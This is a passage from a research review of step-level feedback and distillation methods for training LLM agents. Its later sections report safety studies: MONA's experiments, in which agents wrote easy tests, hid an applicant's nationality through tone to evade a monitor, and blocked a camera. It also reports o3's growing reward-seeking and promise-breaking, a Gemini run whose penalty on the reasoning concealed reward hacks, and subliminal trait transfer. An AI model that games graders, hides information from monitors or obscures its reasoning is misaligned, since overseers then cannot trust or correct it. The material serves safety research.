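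The paper gives 45.7% for the last entry, but the seven scores it is based on average 44.5%. StepOPSD is therefore ahead in only one column, by 2.4 points. It did better on some types of task, especially those where one wrong action spoils the attempt. For example, the larger student solved 79.1% of heating tasks with StepOPSD, 61.9% with GRPO and 75.0% with the best alternative.

The results also depend heavily on the settings. With the default settings, StepOPSD reached 43.8% and 69.5% on ALFWorld, about the same as GRPO. This sensitivity is surprising because the formula changes an advantage by at most 4% with the default settings and about 1% with the better ones, and λ falls to zero over the first 50 of 150 updates. Unless the final adjustment greatly enlarges these changes, much of the difference between settings may be due to chance. The clearest result in the table is that self-distillation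 alone ruined both students' performance on the search tasks.

*TurnSight* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives its grader what happened next in the student's own attempt, instead of using another attempt as the guide, so the information always fits the situation. The grader looks ahead over several distances because a tool call can seem useless at first and prove valuable later, as when a search returns a name that the agent needs only three turns afterwards. TurnSight selects the grades for which these views agree on whether the turn was good or bad. It then compares them with grades from other attempts at the same task and uses the result to strengthen or weaken the advantage, without changing its direction. Qu and colleagues report that this worked on three sets of tool-use tasks, including some unlike the training tasks.

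### Where new knowledge comes from

A model that grades its own work can teach itself something new only because the grader receives information the student didn't have, such as an error message, the location of an object or the final result. The environment supplies this information, and the model works out which of its tokens the information is relevant to.

The experiments on programming problems support this reply. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 42.5% of the problems when it could read the feedback and any successful earlier attempt. After 60 updates, the student solved 48.3% without reading either, so the initial teacher's accuracy didn't limit the student's. Both the extra information and the detailed grading helped. SDPO still beat GRPO when Hübotter and colleagues averaged all its token grades into one number per attempt, which removed the differences between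 tokens but kept what the model had learned from the feedback.

But the environment's information is useful only to a model that can interpret it. For example, an agent that misreads a playing card may still misread it after being told that it lost the game. SDPO outperformed GRPO by a large margin with the 8-billion-parameter model but only slightly with the smallest models of the same family. With an older 1.5-billion-parameter model, SDPO did worse than GRPO.

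An external teacher can still help. In the COPD experiments, the student learned more from attempts made with a stronger model's advice than from its own unaided successes. The environment was the same in both cases, but the adviser could suggest approaches that the student hadn't produced on its own.

How much a student can learn without a stronger teacher also depends on how informative the environment's feedback is. Hübotter and colleagues tried SDPO on programming problems so hard that 64 attempts by the original model had less than a 3% chance of producing a single solution. GTR-Turbo and GRPO would have little to learn from there. SDPO learned from the error messages of failed programs and found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. ALFWorld's feedback is far less informative, since the response to an invalid command is just "Nothing happened".

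## Step feedback and safety

An agent trained on outcome rewards can use any method that passes the final check, including methods its developers would reject. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests can weaken the tests instead of fixing the program. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that call a search tool because the procedure requires it and then guess the answer. Feedback on every step might prevent this, because an overseer (a person or a trusted model) can approve the method as well as the result. Lightman and colleagues made an early version of this argument for mathematics, writing that process supervision more directly rewards a model for following a "human-endorsed chain-of-thought".

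Step feedback keeps an agent to plans the overseer understands only if no other reward reinforces plans the overseer doesn't understand. Reinforcement learning normally trains an agent on the sum of its rewards, so a harmless-looking step becomes more likely if it leads to a large reward later, whether or not the overseer would have approved of the plan.

### Approval without consequences

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed a training method around this condition. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In a situation s, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a that maximises

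r(s, a) + expected sum of all later rewards

MONA looks for the action that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward for the step, and r_A is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer must make this forecast without seeing what the step led to. Opening the microwave, for example, gets no immediate reward, but an overseer who knows that the mug has to be hot would approve of it. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's foresight rather than by discovering which plans lead to reward.

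MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. If an agent stumbles on such a trick during training, ordinary reinforcement learning makes every step of it more likely, whereas MONA makes the first step more likely only if the overseer thought it useful for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues prove formally that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence the current situation and the reward and approval for that action, but no incentive to influence any later situation or reward.

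### Tests, loans and a camera

In the first of three experiments, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was the share of tests it passed, and this reward counted ten times as much as the score for the tests.

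One problem asked for a function that decides whether a triangle is isosceles. If all ten tests use isosceles triangles, every test is correct, but a program that always answers "True" passes them all. Suppose the agent can pass 95% of such easy tests and 60% of thorough ones. The two steps then earn the following rewards:

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | What trains the test-writing step in ordinary RL | What trains it in MONA |
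|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| thorough | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to write easy tests with identical answers. This agent earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. The agent trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. Both methods used the same step rewards, so the step rewards alone did not prevent the hack. MONA prevented it by not passing the program's reward back to the step where the agent wrote the tests.

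The table also shows a limit of this success. MONA removed the reason to write easy tests but didn't encourage thorough ones, because coverage did not affect the scoring model's scores. The result therefore depended partly on the tests the agent tended to write anyway.

In the second experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

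The agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning avoided the monitor's penalties and still scored higher than is possible without knowing the applicant's nationality. It had learned to encode the nationality in the tone of the rewritten application. It praised the "very low debt-to-income ratio" of a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, but warned of "very little disposable income" for an English teacher with the same finances. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the first agent's score dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed the same. The MONA agent's decisions were also about as good as possible without using nationality.

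The experiment shows that an agent can learn to pass itself hidden information, but not that the monitor's penalty caused the first agent to do so. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality, and it still used the hidden code. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

The third experiment used a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box earns 1 point, and a camera ends the game when it detects the first box going in. An agent that blocks the camera with one box can score twice. The researchers varied the training horizon, the number of future steps that training took into account. With a short horizon and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single box as intended, but with a longer horizon it learned to block the camera. When the researchers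 made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

### Approval that depends on results

Farquhar and colleagues rule out approval based on what happened after a step. This excludes step values estimated from outcomes, which pass later rewards back to earlier steps just as ordinary reinforcement learning does. If writing easy tests leads to success 95% of the time, Monte Carlo labelling gives that step a score of 0.95, and an agent trained only on that score still learns the hack.

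Using a separate policy to finish the attempts doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers tried this on the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and its result was used as the approval for the rewritten application. The agent soon learned to influence the frozen model through the tone of its text, and decisions again depended on nationality. Measuring progress under a separate policy, as Setlur and colleagues recommend for faster learning, therefore carries a similar risk when the final reward is flawed.

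Farquhar and colleagues rank several kinds of approval by how strongly they depend on outcomes. In the safest kind, the overseer predicts how well it could finish the task itself after the step, but this excludes plans the overseer couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that predicting how useful the step will be to the agent will often be the better choice. Traders in a prediction market could predict further ahead, but they might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly bet on a high reward. The overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it.

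Among the methods described earlier, ordinary on-policy distillation comes closest to meeting MONA's conditions, because the teacher grades each token without access to what follows it and, in Lu's version, later grades don't count towards earlier tokens. But agreement with the teacher isn't a considered forecast that a step is useful and acceptable. Methods that add an outcome reward, such as ATOD and COPD, or that grade an attempt using knowledge of how it ended, are further from meeting the conditions. GTR doesn't meet them either, because the game's later rewards still train earlier actions.

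### What MONA doesn't prevent

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, for example, the agent could have written a program that recognises the ten test inputs and returns the expected answers. Similarly, a chatbot could flatter its users in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones, and advise developers to make each step small enough to evaluate accurately and too small to do unacceptable harm. This is hard to do with current agents, which can write and run a long program in a single turn.

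The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current step. Removing an incentive to cheat does not guarantee that the agent won't cheat, since it may have acquired a tendency to do so before this training began, or may come across a long hack in which every step happens to look good.

However, an agent trained with MONA can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder, so a human overseer would probably not have approved it. With perfect approval, MONA would in theory find the best possible policy. If the approval exactly equals the value of continuing as some expert would, the agent does at least as well as that expert, which imitation alone doesn't guarantee. In practice,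 the researchers expect MONA to reduce performance and don't recommend it for today's systems. They developed it for future agents whose plans people can't evaluate.

It remains unclear how large the loss is with an imperfect overseer. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the exact approval in the box game with a learned one. Two classifiers estimated how likely a step was to belong to the intended behaviour and to the hack, and the approval was the difference between the estimates. The first two rows below come from the data released with the original paper.

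| Training | Blocked the camera | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row mostly reflects poor training. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and an agent that rarely completes the task has little chance to cheat at it. Heath points out that longer training might restore either the intended behaviour or the hack. The classifiers also needed examples of the hack to learn from, so this form of approval loses MONA's main advantage, that nobody has to recognise the hack in advance.

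### Agents that learn what the grader wants

MONA replaces the problem of multi-step hacking with that of grading single steps well. But an agent can also learn to exploit a step grader, as Choudhury's agent did when it trained for too long on a fixed scorer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that each component added to a reward gives the agent something new to exploit.

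A more worrying possibility is that the agent learns to aim at the grader's approval in general. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect, because an agent that wants approval and an agent that wants to do the task well behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed what models believed about the grader:

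1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, according to which the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences exchanged.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

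The measure for a behaviour f is

gap = rate of f when the grader prefers it − rate of f when the grader opposes it

with the other authority taking the opposite side each time. Setting the two against each other matters. If the documents described only the grader's preference, a helpful model might reasonably conclude that users shared it. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it identified the right one.

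They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete the work only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded completion | Broke it if the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
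|---|---|---|---|
| early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 attempts, so the difference between the two versions is far too large to be chance. Across 14 sets of tasks, the models also sided increasingly with the grader over users and developers on coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Their choices between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

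These graders judged finished work, so the study doesn't show that step graders produce reward-seeking. It does undermine the assumption that an agent approved at every step has learned to value the methods its overseer approves. The agent may instead have learned to predict approval, and Højmark and colleagues warn that such an agent's behaviour may change when no grader is present or when the grader is flawed. More frequent feedback could correct bad steps earlier, but it also gives the agent more evidence of what the grader approves. The o3 results don't show which effect is larger.

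### When feedback changes the written reasoning

Developers can sometimes detect these problems by reading an agent's reasoning. Højmark and colleagues report that a late version of o3, when asked for an odd number, noticed that the grader rewarded even ones and wrote that it would follow the grader. Step feedback often covers this reasoning as well as the action, and training on that feedback can make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the agent is doing.

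*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, and Cheng quotes the report on the forum LessWrong (*Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

| Over the course of training | Change |
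|---|---|
| words related to reward hacking in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| features of solutions associated with reward hacking | rose by 26% |
| share of reward hacks the reasoning didn't mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored this run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had become more common. If the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks, the number that the model didn't mention in its reasoning roughly quadrupled. The reasoning was still useful at the end, because the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks there. In a comparable run where the process that set the penalty could no longer see the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison makes the penalty a much more likely cause here than in MONA's loan experiment. Google cites the accident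 as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The finding may also apply to methods that train thoughts directly, such as GTR, GTR-Turbo and LEAP, and to on-policy distillation when it grades reasoning tokens. None of them has been shown to have this effect, and their training signal is different. Google's penalty discouraged the model from mentioning a shortcut, while GTR's corrector replaces a misread card with the right one. Learning to read the cards correctly should improve the agent's reasoning and gives it no obvious incentive to conceal anything.

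GTR could still lead to the same problem, because it trains thoughts and actions on different signals. If the game's reward favours a shortcut that the corrector would never describe, the agent could learn to write an approved thought and take the shortcut anyway. This is unlikely on Points24, where the rules leave little room for cheating, but a software agent with access to its own tests has more opportunity. Neither success rates nor ratings of how sensible the thoughts sound would reveal the problem. A better test, modelled on the nationality swap in the loan experiment, would change a fact in the agent's thought and check whether its action changes too.

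For now, a cautious developer could train the agent's thoughts only where the agent needs help with the task, and avoid penalizing thoughts for misconduct. Some of the agent's reasoning would then remain usable as evidence.

### Traits inherited from the teacher

A teacher can also pass on behaviour that nobody intended to teach. For example, a teacher that has learned to weaken tests will give a high probability to a student's attempt to do so, and on-policy distillation will reinforce that attempt. Højmark and colleagues' results make this a practical concern, since a teacher that gained its skill through reinforcement learning without safety training may also have learned to pursue reward.

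A teacher model could also pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them, which would be harder to block. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another experiment, the teacher had learned harmful behaviour, and students trained on its numbers sometimes gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations.

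The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A proof by Cloud and colleagues helps explain why. If both models start from the same parameters and the teacher has moved a small step away from them, training the student to imitate the teacher on any text, even text that never mentions the trait, moves the student toward the teacher, or at least not away from it. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues later traced much of the effect to the few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. They also found that paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress the effect.

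These students learned by fine-tuning on the teacher's text, so the results may not carry over unchanged to teachers that score steps or grade tokens. Hidden transfer also requires a shared starting point, so it seems less likely between a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, which have different parameters even if they belong to the same family. Lu's experiment, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning taught a fresh copy of the model it started from, meets the requirement exactly. Developers would also meet it if they trained a group of specialists from one base model and then merged them into a single student by distillation.

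Self-distillation and GTR-Turbo's merged checkpoints also share the student's starting point. They add no traits from an outside model during that stage, but they can preserve bad habits the student already has. An external teacher from another model family lowers the risk of hidden transfer, but it can still teach bad habits that are visible in its text. Filtering that text for suspicious content would catch some of these habits, but filtering didn't stop hidden transfer in the number experiments, so developers also need to test the trained student for the traits that worry them.
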